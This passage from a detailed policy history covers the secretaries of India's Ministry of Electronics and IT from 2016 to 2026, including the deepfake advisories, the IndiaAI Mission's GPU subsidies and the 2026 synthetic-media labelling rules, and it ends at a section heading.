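# Secretaries of India's Ministry of Electronics and IT and their record on AI governance, 2016 to 2026

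## The office of secretary and its holders from 2016 to August 2023

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) administers India's internet law and leads the central government's policy on artificial intelligence. A cabinet minister heads the ministry, supported by a junior minister called the minister of state. Its senior civil servant is the secretary, often called the IT secretary in the press. Since the government created the ministry in July 2016, five officers have held the post as regular appointees and two more have filled in during gaps. All seven came from the Indian Administrative Service (IAS), the senior civil service. The present secretary, S. Krishnan, took over in September 2023. He was still in office on 4 December 2026, when IANS reported his call for India to develop its own robotics products instead of only supporting inventions from elsewhere (*India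 must move early on physical AI, robotics to build deep-tech edge*, 2026).

Judging what any of these secretaries did about AI takes care because the ministry acts under one name. A rule issued in a secretary's second year may have been the minister's idea, the secretary's, or the work of a predecessor. It therefore matters whether the secretary personally did or said something, the minister decided it, or it only happened during the secretary's tenure, because only a secretary's own acts and words are good evidence of what he or she wanted.

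### What the ministry covers

In 2016 the government split the ministry that handled both information technology and telecommunications into two. *There's A New IT Ministry And It's Looking At Everyone's Aadhaar Cards* (HuffPost India, 2016) listed the new IT ministry's subjects as existing IT laws, IT-enabled services, electronics, IT education, e-governance, e-commerce and the authority that issues Aadhaar numbers, India's national identity numbers. The formal allocation, which the Cabinet Secretariat notified on 18 July 2016, was broader. According to The Hindu, it gave the ministry all policy on information technology, electronics and the internet, except the licensing of internet service providers.

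MeitY's remit shrank a little in November 2020. In a memorandum that month, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2020) told officials that it was now responsible for films and programmes from online providers, and for news on online platforms. Faked videos on social networks are therefore mainly MeitY's responsibility, while streaming series fall under Information and Broadcasting.

AI policy developed within this general mandate. SEMICON India's conference profile *S Krishnan* describes a ministry mission that ranges from e-governance and semiconductor manufacturing to internet governance, "Emerging Technologies" and a secure cyberspace. For most of these years AI was one of many responsibilities, and often a smaller one than electronics factories or digital payments.

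### What the secretary does

*Functionaries and Functions*, published by the Department of Legal Affairs, describes the job of a secretary in the central government. The secretary is the ministry's administrative head and the minister's principal adviser on all matters of policy and administration, with a responsibility that is "complete and undivided". The secretary is also the ministry's chief accounting authority. Other posts come with the job. Krishnan, for example, chairs the National Internet Exchange of India, according to the IANS report *Need to build trust, resilience and security across internet ecosystem* (2026).

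Outsiders learn little from a secretary's advice to a minister because it normally stays in the files. But the secretary also holds some powers in his own right, the most striking of which is approving orders that block online content. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) lets the central government, or an officer it specially authorises, order such blocking. The grounds, reproduced in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, are the sovereignty and integrity of India, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with foreign states, public order, and preventing incitement to certain serious offences connected with these. Neither falsehood alone nor the use of AI is a ground for blocking.

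The procedure is in the Government of India's *Procedure and Safeguards for Blocking* rules (2009), made under the IT Act. These Blocking Rules predate MeitY and name the "Secretary, Department of Information Technology", the post that became the MeitY secretary's. An ordinary request goes through these steps:

1. A ministry, state government or central agency sends its request to the Designated Officer, an official of at least joint secretary rank.
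2. The Designated Officer tries to identify whoever posted the material, or the intermediary hosting it, and gives them at least 48 hours to reply. An intermediary is a service that stores or carries other people's content, such as a social network or a messaging app.
3. A committee considers the request. The Designated Officer chairs it, and the law, home affairs and broadcasting ministries and India's computer emergency response team send representatives.
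4. The committee's recommendation goes to the secretary. If the secretary approves, the Designated Officer issues the blocking direction. If not, the requesting body gets a refusal.

In an emergency, Rule 9 allows the secretary to issue an interim blocking direction without hearing the other side, provided that he records his reasons in writing. The Designated Officer must bring the matter to the committee within 48 hours, and the secretary then passes the final order. If he decides against blocking, he must revoke the interim direction. The Designated Officer needs the secretary's approval before proceeding against an intermediary that disobeys an emergency direction.

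The secretary has no comparable discretion over a court's blocking order, because the Designated Officer must act as the court directs. A separate Review Committee must meet at least once every two months and can set aside blocking directions that fall outside section 69A.

The secretary still works for a minister. When MeitY blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, in June 2020, two weeks after a deadly border clash, the move was not generally seen as a civil servant's initiative. But the secretary makes the legal decision on a blocking request, while the government makes the rules, and the Blocking Rules open with the words "the Central Government hereby makes". Blocking is the power most clearly the secretary's own, but individual secretaries' use of it is among the hardest parts of their record to trace, because rule 16 requires strict confidentiality about requests, complaints and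 the action taken on them.

### Who held the post

Aruna Sharma was secretary when the ministry was created, but she left within weeks. At the end of July 2016 the government had her swap jobs with the steel secretary, Aruna Sundararajan, according to a news agency report in Millennium Post, *Major Secy-level reshuffle; Aruna Sharma new Steel Secy* (2016). Sundararajan also began looking after the telecom department in May 2017. The government then moved her there permanently and gave MeitY to Ajay Prakash Sawhney, as MediaNama reported in *Aruna Sundararajan is now permanent Telecom Secretary*. The Department of Telecommunications (2017) dated her regular appointment from 23 June 2017.

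The table gives the full sequence. "Additional charge" means temporary responsibility for a vacant post, which an officer holds alongside a main job.

| Holder | Period | Basis | Cabinet minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aruna Sharma | July 2016 | In post at the ministry's creation | Ravi Shankar Prasad |
| Aruna Sundararajan | Appointed late July 2016; to June 2017 | Regular | Ravi Shankar Prasad |
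| Ajay Prakash Sawhney | June 2017 to 28 February 2022 | Regular | Ravi Shankar Prasad; Ashwini Vaishnaw from July 2021 |
| K. Rajaraman | 28 February to early May 2022 | Additional charge | Ashwini Vaishnaw |
| Alkesh Kumar Sharma | 5 May 2022 to 31 August 2023 | Regular | Ashwini Vaishnaw |
| Anurag Jain | 1 to 10 September 2023 | Additional charge | Ashwini Vaishnaw |
| S. Krishnan | Since 11 September 2023 | Regular | Ashwini Vaishnaw |

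Sawhney must have retired by the end of February 2022, although Tech Observer's *Top IAS Alkesh Kumar Sharma is new MeitY Secretary* gave the date as 31 March. Indian Mandarins' *Appointments & recommendations (GoI)* (2022) reported that personnel orders of 28 February gave Rajaraman, the telecom secretary, additional charge of MeitY following Sawhney's retirement. The next day, Indian Masterminds' *IAS Officer K Rajaraman Gets Addl. Charges of Secy, Ministry of Electronics* (2022) gave the same date and added that the order took immediate effect. Sawhney had also turned 60 on 4 February, and IAS officers normally retire on the last day of the month in which they reach that age.

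The Department of Personnel and Training (2022) announced Alkesh Kumar Sharma's appointment on 2 May, and he took charge three days later, according to Ten News' *Alkesh Kumar Sharma assumes charge as new Secretary for Ministry of Electronics* (2022). Rajaraman again received additional charge from 21 May to 29 June to cover Sharma's leave, Indian Masterminds reported in *IAS K Rajaraman Got Addl Charge of Secretary, Ministry Of Electronics* (2022).

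Anurag Jain, the road transport secretary, filled the other gap, the ten days between Sharma's retirement on 31 August 2023 and Krishnan's arrival on 11 September. Indian Masterminds' *IAS Anurag Jain Gets Additional Charge of Secretary, Ministry of Electronics* (2023) links his temporary appointment to Sharma's retirement.

The Department of Personnel and Training (2023) appointed Krishnan in Sharma's place in an order dated 31 August 2023. Some press reports say Krishnan succeeded Sawhney, but this omits Sharma's sixteen months in the office. Krishnan reaches the normal retirement age in June 2027. A list that the Department of Personnel and Training (2022) attached to a letter about mid-career training gives his date of birth as 29 June 1967 and his retirement date as 30 June 2027. The list marks all such dates as tentative, but Indian Masterminds also gives June 2027 as the end of his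 MeitY tenure.

### Sundararajan and Sawhney, 2016 to 2022

During Sundararajan's eleven months as secretary, the ministry produced little that could count as an AI policy. The commerce ministry set up the government's first national task force on AI in August 2017, two months after she moved to telecoms.

Sawhney, an engineer by training, served for more than four and a half years, longer than any other secretary so far. In February 2018, about eight months into his term, MeitY set up four committees to prepare for a national AI programme. One covered data and computing platforms for AI; another, national missions in key sectors; a third, technological capabilities, skills and research; and the fourth, cybersecurity, safety, and legal and ethical issues. The ministry's AI work therefore included governance from the start, but the programme was mostly about building an industry, and the committees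 could only make recommendations.

MeitY also had a rival inside the government. In the budget speech of the same month, the finance minister, Arun Jaitley, asked NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, to start a national AI programme. NITI Aayog published a national AI strategy in June 2018, and in 2019 both bodies were seeking money for overlapping AI programmes. The government asked a committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, to define each body's role. NITI Aayog published principles for responsible AI in 2021, so the best-known Indian document on AI ethics from Sawhney's time came from outside his ministry. India had no large funded AI programme until the IndiaAI Mission of March 2024, two years after he retired.

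The two bodies did work together on RAISE 2020 ("Responsible AI for Social Empowerment"), an online summit in October 2020. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened it and spoke about the need for transparent algorithms and public trust. The summit is thin evidence about Sawhney, because his ministry co-hosted it but the statement of principle people remember came from the prime minister.

The Internet Governance Forum's *H.E. Mr. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, an admiring profile, credits Sawhney with bringing "tremendous focus" to public digital platforms, including the UPI payment system, the DigiLocker document store and the CoWIN vaccination system. It also credits him with contributing to policies on electronics, software and semiconductors, and to national strategies on blockchain and additive manufacturing (3D printing). AI is not listed among these contributions. This doesn't prove he neglected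 it, and he spoke at a plenary session on AI in government, but a profile that mentions 3D printing would presumably have mentioned an AI strategy if he had been known for one. His position on platforms is a little clearer, as he said publicly in August 2018 that social media services with large numbers of users should behave responsibly.

The IT Rules of February 2021 put that concern into law. They were probably the most important development in AI governance during his tenure, although they were hardly about AI. Under the safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act, an intermediary is not liable for what its users post as long as it meets certain legal duties. The 2021 rules set out those duties, and an intermediary that fails to meet them risks losing the protection. For this threat to work, the government does not need to fine a platform or prove that the platform itself published anything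 unlawful.

Every intermediary had to tell users what they may not post, run a complaints system, and remove unlawful material within 36 hours of a court order or government notification. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India also had to appoint a compliance officer resident in the country, among other duties. Large messaging services had to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised agency ordered it. WhatsApp challenged this requirement in court, arguing that it was incompatible with encryption.

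Two provisions bore directly on AI. The first gave platforms 24 hours after a complaint from the person concerned to act against intimate images or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images". Victims of deepfakes therefore had a remedy before most Indian officials were using the word. The second required the largest services to "endeavour" to use automated tools to find child sexual abuse material, with human oversight and periodic reviews of the tools' accuracy, fairness and bias. MeitY's December 2018 draft went much further and would have required intermediaries in general to find and remove unlawful content automatically.

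Both the draft and the final rules date from Sawhney's term, and his officials must have done much of the work on them. But the public decision was political, so the rules cannot fairly be called his. Ravi Shankar Prasad, the IT minister, presented them with Prakash Javadekar, the broadcasting minister, whose ministry was to administer the part on online news and streaming. MeitY based its deepfake and AI advisories of 2023 and 2024 on the rules, and later its labelling requirements for synthetic media.

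### Sharma, May 2022 to August 2023

Alkesh Kumar Sharma came to MeitY from the Cabinet Secretariat. According to Ten News, he had spent most of his earlier career in infrastructure, working on highways, industrial corridors and the Kochi metro. MeitY then entered the busiest period of internet lawmaking in its short history. Politicians represented this work in public, above all Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state.

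The first change to the IT Rules shows that a secretary's dates in office prove little about who was responsible for a policy. In October 2022 the government created Grievance Appellate Committees, to which users can appeal when a platform rejects their complaint or leaves it unresolved. The central government appoints the members, and critics objected that officials would now make the final decision, short of the courts, on what platforms take down. The amendment was made during Sharma's term, but MeitY had published the draft for consultation in early June 2022, when he was on leave and Rajaraman had charge of the ministry.

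An amendment of April 2023 went further. It added rules for online gaming and provided for a government fact-check unit that could label content about the central government's business as fake, false or misleading. Platforms that kept such content up would risk losing their safe harbour. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the fact-check provision in the Bombay High Court. Two judges split in January 2024, and in September a third sided with the challengers, so the court struck the provision down as unconstitutional. The ruling was a defeat for governing speech through safe harbour, at least where the government would decide what was true about itself, but the appeal committees remained in place.

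Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, Sharma's last month as secretary. Businessworld called it the outcome of almost five years of drafts and consultations, most of which came before his tenure. Vaishnaw took the bill through Parliament. The act governs how organisations may process digital personal data, usually on the basis of consent. It does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, an exemption that matters a great deal to AI developers. A company that trains a model on public social media posts may therefore not need consent under the act for much of that material.

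India's international role in AI grew over the same months. In November 2022 the members of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors joint work on responsible AI, chose India as their incoming chair. Chandrasekhar represented India at the meeting in Tokyo. India hosted the group's summit in December 2023, by which time Krishnan was secretary. Sharma also held an international post, on a United Nations panel of experts on internet governance. MediaNama dated his appointment to August 2022. The post concerned the internet broadly and is not evidence of his views on AI.

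Those views are hard to establish even for the period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the regulation of AI became a public question in India. The prominent answers came from ministers, and they differed. In April 2023 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI or regulation of its growth. Two months later Chandrasekhar said that the government would regulate AI to protect users from harm. In March he had presented plans for a Digital India Act, which would replace the IT Act and include rules for high-risk AI systems.

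Businessworld listed that act among the work awaiting Krishnan and expected it to cover AI regulation, cybersecurity, online safety and privacy. It attributed the project to MeitY and did not quote Sharma on it. The ministry had not published a draft when Sharma retired, so Krishnan took over an unfulfilled promise to regulate AI, along with a data protection law that still needed detailed rules.

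## The deepfake and AI advisories and the IndiaAI Mission, September 2023 to September 2025

MeitY did not follow the promise to regulate AI with a bill. In Krishnan's first six months as secretary, it issued four advisories, letters telling online platforms what it expected of them. The first two, in November and December 2023, dealt with deepfakes. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told companies to get the government's permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users, and two weeks later it withdrew that demand in the fourth advisory. Between the two March advisories, the Cabinet approved funding for the IndiaAI Mission.

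### The deepfake advisories of 2023

According to Odisha News Times' *Union Government issues advisory to social media intermediaries to identify misinformation*, MeitY's November advisory asked the largest social media services to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to discourage users from posting them, and to remove such content within 36 hours of a report. Fox Mandal's *MeitY Asks Social Media Intermediaries to Identify Deepfakes* dates the ministry's press release to 7 November 2023.

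*The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) gives the deadline as 24 hours. The confusion may come from the rules themselves. MeitY's reply to a question in Parliament, *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), gives platforms 36 hours to act on a complaint from an impersonated person. A few lines later, it repeats the rules' 24-hour limit for such complaints, which a cautious platform would have followed.

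Sources also disagree about the date of the December advisory. The law firm JSA puts it at 23 December, but MeitY told Parliament that it issued the letter on 26 December 2023, and it used the same date in its own letter of 1 March. This time it wrote to all intermediaries, not only the largest. They were to:

- explain the prohibited types of content when a user first registered, and remind users at every login
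- warn users of the criminal penalties
- identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes
- offer a simple way to report violations, for example inside the app
- obey the Grievance Appellate Committees' orders on time

MeitY also wanted extra measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, which had little to do with deepfakes. It warned that platforms would lose their safe harbour if they did not comply.

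Most of this restated the IT Rules of 2021. In a press release reprinted in CRN's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, the ministry presented the letter as the outcome of a month of talks between platforms and Chandrasekhar, the minister of state.

### The permission demand of 1 March 2024

The next advisory came as a general election approached, and followed a dispute over how Google's chatbot, Gemini, answered a user who asked whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist. Sinha recounts that Chandrasekhar said online that the response directly violated the rules for intermediaries and provisions of criminal law.

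The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), covered much more than deepfakes. Anyone making an "under-testing / unreliable" AI model available to users in India needed the government's explicit permission. They also had to label its output as possibly unreliable, and MeitY suggested using a pop-up to tell users. The permission clause, which NDTV quoted when the advisory came out, also covered "software(s) or algorithm(s)", so on paper it could have applied to almost any new online feature.

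Services that let users make synthetic text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake were also to attach a permanent label or metadata showing that the material was synthetic or who had made it. Platforms were to ensure that their systems did not permit any bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections. MeitY wanted immediate compliance and a report on the action taken within 15 days. It warned that breaking the IT Act or the IT Rules could lead to prosecution.

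Startups protested that only large companies could afford the testing and approvals. Both ministers responded on 4 March, according to Lokmat Times' *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024). Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister, said the advisory protected citizens and the democratic process. He said it applied to models on social media platforms, not to people working on AI for healthcare or agriculture. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that startups were exempt. He described the process as "an insurance policy" for platforms that consumers might otherwise sue.

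MeitY had addressed the letter to "all intermediaries / platforms" and included none of these limits, so the basis for a startup's exemption was a minister's social media post.

### The dispute over MeitY's powers

Critics objected that the ministry had no legal power to demand permission. Sinha pointed out that MeitY had cited no provision allowing it to require prior approval, and that an advisory can only clarify existing law. JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) found a power in the IT Rules to issue guidance to publishers, but doubted that this power extended to AI governance. No Indian law defined the key terms "under-tested" and "unreliable" either. Since all language models make mistakes, a company could not tell whether its model needed permission.

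Sinha also disputed the insurance argument. If permission protected a platform from liability, some law had to provide that protection, and Chandrasekhar had not named one. It was also unclear why startups should go without the protection.

According to JSA, Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar both confirmed that the advisory was not binding and only encouraged voluntary compliance. This is a fair answer to the legal objection, since a ministry needs no statute to give advice. But it is hard to reconcile with a letter that set a reporting deadline and raised the prospect of prosecution.

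Ignoring even a non-binding advisory is risky for a platform. MeitY could later cite it to show what care the IT Rules require, and a court that agreed might deny the platform its safe harbour. For deepfakes, this threat had some legal basis because the rules already prohibited impersonation and misinformation. The rules contained no similar duty to seek permission, so that demand was the legally weakest part of the advisory.

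### The revision of 15 March

On 15 March MeitY issued a replacement advisory. Udayavani quoted it as issued "in suppression of" the earlier one, presumably meaning "in supersession of". The table draws on the 1 March letter and on JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*.

| Subject | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-tested or unreliable models | Government permission needed | No permission needed |
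| Report to the ministry | Within 15 days | Dropped |
| Telling users that output may be unreliable | Required | Kept |
| Labels or metadata on synthetic content | To identify the service or the first creator | Kept, and extended to whoever later alters the content |
| Unlawful content | As defined by the IT Act and IT Rules | Also content unlawful under any other law |

The revision was therefore only a partial retreat, and it widened some duties. It also remained unclear who had to comply. Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight* says MeitY reportedly sent the revision to eight large services, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and ShareChat, while JSA read the duties as covering all intermediaries and platforms. JSA also noted that MeitY had still not said what counted as unreliable or what label would be acceptable.

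*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) gives the most favourable reading of the episode. It argues that the quick withdrawal showed a government that wanted AI's economic benefits, was willing to change course, and would step in when problems arose instead of regulating in advance. The ministry did listen, and two weeks is fast, but much of what it corrected was its own drafting. Nachiappan also thought that the ministers' first clarifications had "muddied the waters further". Sinha, writing before the revision, compared the advisory to a draft encryption policy that the government published in 2015 and withdrew within a month. Later amendments to the IT Rules gave the labelling idea legal force.

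### Krishnan's part in the advisories

Krishnan's role in this is unclear. Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group, signed the letter of 1 March. The ministers defended it, and Krishnan seems to have made no public comment on it that month. Chatterjee is unlikely to have decided alone that AI companies needed the government's permission, but it is not publicly known whether the idea came from Krishnan or a minister, or whether Krishnan argued against it.

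He did refer to the revised text in passing at a media conference in February 2025. Bose (2025), in *MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan on AI enforcement and news publishers' role*, quotes him as saying that an "advisory committee" had issued guidelines on 15 March 2024 that addressed some concerns. He also accepted that enforcement was a large part of the deepfake problem, and suggested automated detection, cooperation between platforms and regulators, clear penalties, and teaching users to recognise and report fakes. His remarks suggest that he was comfortable with the revised advisory, but they don't show what he thought of the permission demand.

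### The IndiaAI Mission

Krishnan's own views are much easier to find on the spending side. The Cabinet, chaired by Modi, approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore, or nearly 104 billion rupees, over five years. Krishnan has put this at about $1.25 billion. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* lists seven components:

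- Computing: at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, built up with private companies
- Models: Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build applications, and models for particular sectors
- Data: a single platform for non-personal datasets
- Applications: AI tools for problems put forward by ministries and states
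- Skills: more university courses, and training labs in smaller cities
- Startup finance: funding for young AI companies
- Safe and trusted AI: research projects, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks

As with the advisories, a minister spoke publicly for the IndiaAI Mission. The government's press release, *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (PIB, 2024), quoted Chandrasekhar.

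IndiaAI, a division of the government company Digital India Corporation, manages the mission day to day. The corporation's *Organization Profile* lists it among seven divisions, including those for semiconductors and language technology. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary in MeitY, was the mission's chief executive until 2026, when he left to head the National Testing Agency, according to Indian Television's *Priyank Bharti appointed MeitY Additional Secretary, NIC DG* (2026). Saurabh Vijay, who also heads the Aadhaar authority, took over on 5 June, according to webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

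The Cabinet's announcement gave the secretary no named position in the mission. His authority over it comes from heading the ministry's administration. He does not deserve credit for each grant or chip order, but he can more reasonably be credited with the overall design, since he has explained the reasoning behind it several times.

### Paying users instead of builders

In 2024 the ministry was still deciding whether to create computing capacity by paying private companies part of the cost of building data centres (viability gap funding) or by giving users vouchers for computing time. Krishnan mentioned both options at an industry summit that year, according to Inc42's *India's AI Regulations Won't Deter Innovation*.

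The government chose to support users. In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), a public interview at a Washington think tank, he explained that paying builders would have been "a limiting factor". He did not elaborate, but the likely meaning is that grants to builders would have produced only as much capacity as the grant budget could support. If the government instead helps customers to pay, companies have a reason to invest their own money. The scheme works roughly as follows:

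1. IndiaAI invites companies to supply GPU time. It published the first call on 16 August 2024, according to a government answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025), Parliament's upper house.
2. Companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid becomes the reference price. After three rounds the average was nearly Rs 115 per GPU hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).
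3. The successful companies acquire and run the chips.
4. Startups, researchers and students apply for time, and the mission approves a number of GPU hours for each project.
5. The user pays a reduced rate and the government covers the rest. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, gives the user's price as about Rs 65 an hour, which would leave the government paying around Rs 50 of the average price.

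Krishnan calls this "a relatively capital-light infrastructure model" in Choudhury and Tripathi's 2026 interview, *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*. The model brought in chips quickly. Ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs in the first round, and by December 2025 the government counted 38,000, nearly four times the original target, according to PIB.

A GPU supplier with few customers has to bear the cost of idle chips, and by October 2026 this had become a problem. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", and that the government would probably encourage suppliers to sell their capacity abroad at commercial rates. MeitY also changed the terms for the next 10,000 GPUs so that the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the successful bidders and pass it on to users as they apply.

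This moves much of the risk back to the state, which will now pay for computing time before it knows who wants it. That is quite different from the model Krishnan described in Washington. If the purchase covered every hour of all 10,000 chips at the earlier average price, it would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, roughly half the mission's budget. The real commitment is presumably smaller, and users' fees would recover some of it.

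### Results so far

Vaishnaw told Parliament on 22 July 2026 that the IndiaAI Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The mission had selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 large and 8 small. It had also awarded 686 fellowships at 178 institutions, and its innovation contests had led to 62 prototypes and 20 working applications.

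Divided among 38,000 chips, 9.3 million GPU hours is only about ten days of continuous use per chip. The total may leave out chips set aside for the companies building large models, and some of the 38,000 may not have been running, but the figure fits the official's complaint about weak demand.

The models already released include two from the startup Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Developers keep the intellectual property. However, the government was considering taking a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

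Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that the mission had deliberately started its work on models later than its other work. Officials and others had first argued over whether India needed its own foundation model or could rely on open-source ones, and came to think it needed both. Krishnan said an Indian model would have to compete globally on technology, usability and price.

Other figures include both planned and finished work. The government has approved 543 data and AI labs, but in July only 27 were operating and another 188 were under way. Of 58 approved AI centres of excellence, 22 had started by August.

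Sahdev argues that the mission spends on the wrong things. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, which found that computing subsidies take more than 40% of the budget. Sahdev reasons that computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while good data in India's many languages does not appear by itself. There is a case for some subsidy, since lower prices in five years do little for a researcher who needs chips now. But the unused capacity strengthens Sahdev's argument, and Krishnan partly agrees with it. At CSIS, Krishnan called making enough Indian data available in usable form "a crucial challenge".

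### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The safe and trusted AI component includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which is meant to carry out Indian research on AI safety and develop testing methods, standards and ways of assessing risk that suit Indian conditions. Nadkarni wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* in August 2026 that the government had established the institute. A few days earlier, ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) described it as "being established". The institute probably exists as a programme but is not yet fully built.

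Most of the visible work is in research projects elsewhere under the same component. Nadkarni counts 13, on subjects including bias, explainability, privacy, deepfake detection and risk assessment. MeitY's advisories had told platforms to find synthetic content without saying how, and the deepfake projects could eventually help with that. Nadkarni's account does not mention the institute testing any particular model. The March 2024 permission demand would have required the government to judge whether models were reliable, and more than two years later there was little public sign that it had a body ready to do so.

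## Labelling rules, governance guidelines and the AI summit, October 2025 to April 2026

MeitY's 2024 advisories had asked platforms to label synthetic media, but the ministry's power to compel them was doubtful. It made labelling mandatory by amending the IT Rules, publishing a draft on 22 October 2025 and the final amendments on 10 February 2026. During the same months, the ministry released AI Governance Guidelines that advised against hurried regulation, and Krishnan prepared for an international AI summit in Delhi.

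### From the draft to the final rules

The draft defined synthetically generated information as any information created or altered by computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true", in the wording that IIPRD quotes. This was broad enough that an AI-written product review could have qualified. The final definition, set out in SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026), covers only sound and images that appear real and show a person or event in a way that people would probably take for the real thing. It includes a faked photograph of a riot but not an obvious cartoon.

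The final rules also exclude routine editing, technical correction, transcription, translation, subtitling and dubbing, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026). The exclusions apply only to people who act in good faith and do not intend to create false or misleading records. The day after notifying the rules, MeitY said that educational material made with AI needs no label if it does not misrepresent anything, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*.

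MeitY's draft *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Rules 2021* (2025) would have required labels to cover at least 10% of a picture or play during the first 10% of an audio clip, so a ten-minute podcast would have opened with a one-minute notice. The final rules require only that a label be prominent.

The table gives the main differences. It draws on the draft text, Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* and an analysis by the human rights group WITNESS, *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026).

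| Subject | Draft, October 2025 | Final rules, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Any information that appears authentic | Sound and images that could pass for a real person or event |
| Routine editing | No explicit exclusion | Excluded, if in good faith |
| Label | At least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of the audio | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Metadata | An alternative to a label | Needed as well, where technically feasible |
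| Unlawful synthetic content | No duty to filter it | Automated or other measures to prevent it |
| Deadline for obeying a takedown order | Unchanged at 36 hours | Three hours |

The largest social media services have further duties, most of which were already in the draft. They must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take reasonable technical steps to check the answer, and make sure synthetic material carries a label.

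The last two rows of the table were new in February. The three-hour deadline applies to all unlawful content that a court or the government orders a platform to remove, whether or not it involves AI. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two. The rules took effect on 20 February, ten days after MeitY notified them.

### A cloned voice under the final rules

Suppose that someone takes real footage of a film actor and adds a clone of her voice, recommending an investment scheme she has never heard of. The rules would apply roughly as follows:

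1. The clip counts as synthetically generated information. The footage is real, but the altered sound makes the actor appear to say something she did not.
2. The voice-cloning service should have tried to prevent it. Freshfields lists false depictions of people that are likely to deceive among the content that such services must use technical measures to stop. A label would not make the clip acceptable.
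3. If the service makes the clip anyway, it should attach a label and metadata, including an identifier that points back to the service.
4. When the user uploads the clip to a large platform, the platform asks whether it is synthetic. The user, being a fraudster, says no. The platform must then check the answer with automated tools or some other suitable method.
5. If the clip gets through, the actor can complain. The two-hour limit probably applies, because the rule on intimate images also covers impersonation. If a court or an authorised official orders removal instead, the platform has three hours.
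6. A platform that knowingly leaves the clip up risks losing its safe harbour, so the actor could try to hold it liable for the fraudster's content.

But if a film studio uses AI to dub the actor's real interview into Tamil and translates her faithfully, the exclusion for good-faith dubbing should cover it, even though the technology may be the same.

The fourth step is the weakest. WITNESS reports that in its own tests, detection tools gave inconsistent results across file types and settings, with many false alarms and misses. A platform that relies on these tools could let the fraud through and label a genuine recording of police violence as synthetic. The rules give the person who posted that recording no notice and no appeal.

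WITNESS also objects to the metadata. The identifier shows which service handled a file but does not record what the AI changed, and the rules do not require an open standard that other platforms could read. In the example, the metadata might help investigators trace the voice-cloning service, but a viewer would learn little from it.

### Secretaries and the review of takedown orders

A separate amendment in October 2025 gave secretaries the task of reviewing takedown orders. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) says that, from 15 November, only a senior official can order a platform to remove unlawful material, normally a joint secretary or, in the police, a deputy inspector general. The order must give its legal basis and the exact location of the content. An officer of at least secretary rank must review all orders every month to check that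 they are necessary and proportionate.

Krishnan does not review every order, because the reviewer comes from whichever government issued it, central or state. This review is separate from his power to approve blocking under section 69A. But the amendment fits his reported views. Two weeks before it, Storyboard18's *MeitY Secretary stresses prudence in government takedown orders of online content* (2025) reported that he had asked officials for more caution, clearer wording and a standard format in takedown notices.

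The February amendments made this safeguard less useful, because a platform now has three hours to take content down, while the secretary's review may come weeks later. A wrongly removed video about an election or a protest could be restored after the review, but few people may want to watch it by then.

### Krishnan's defence of labelling

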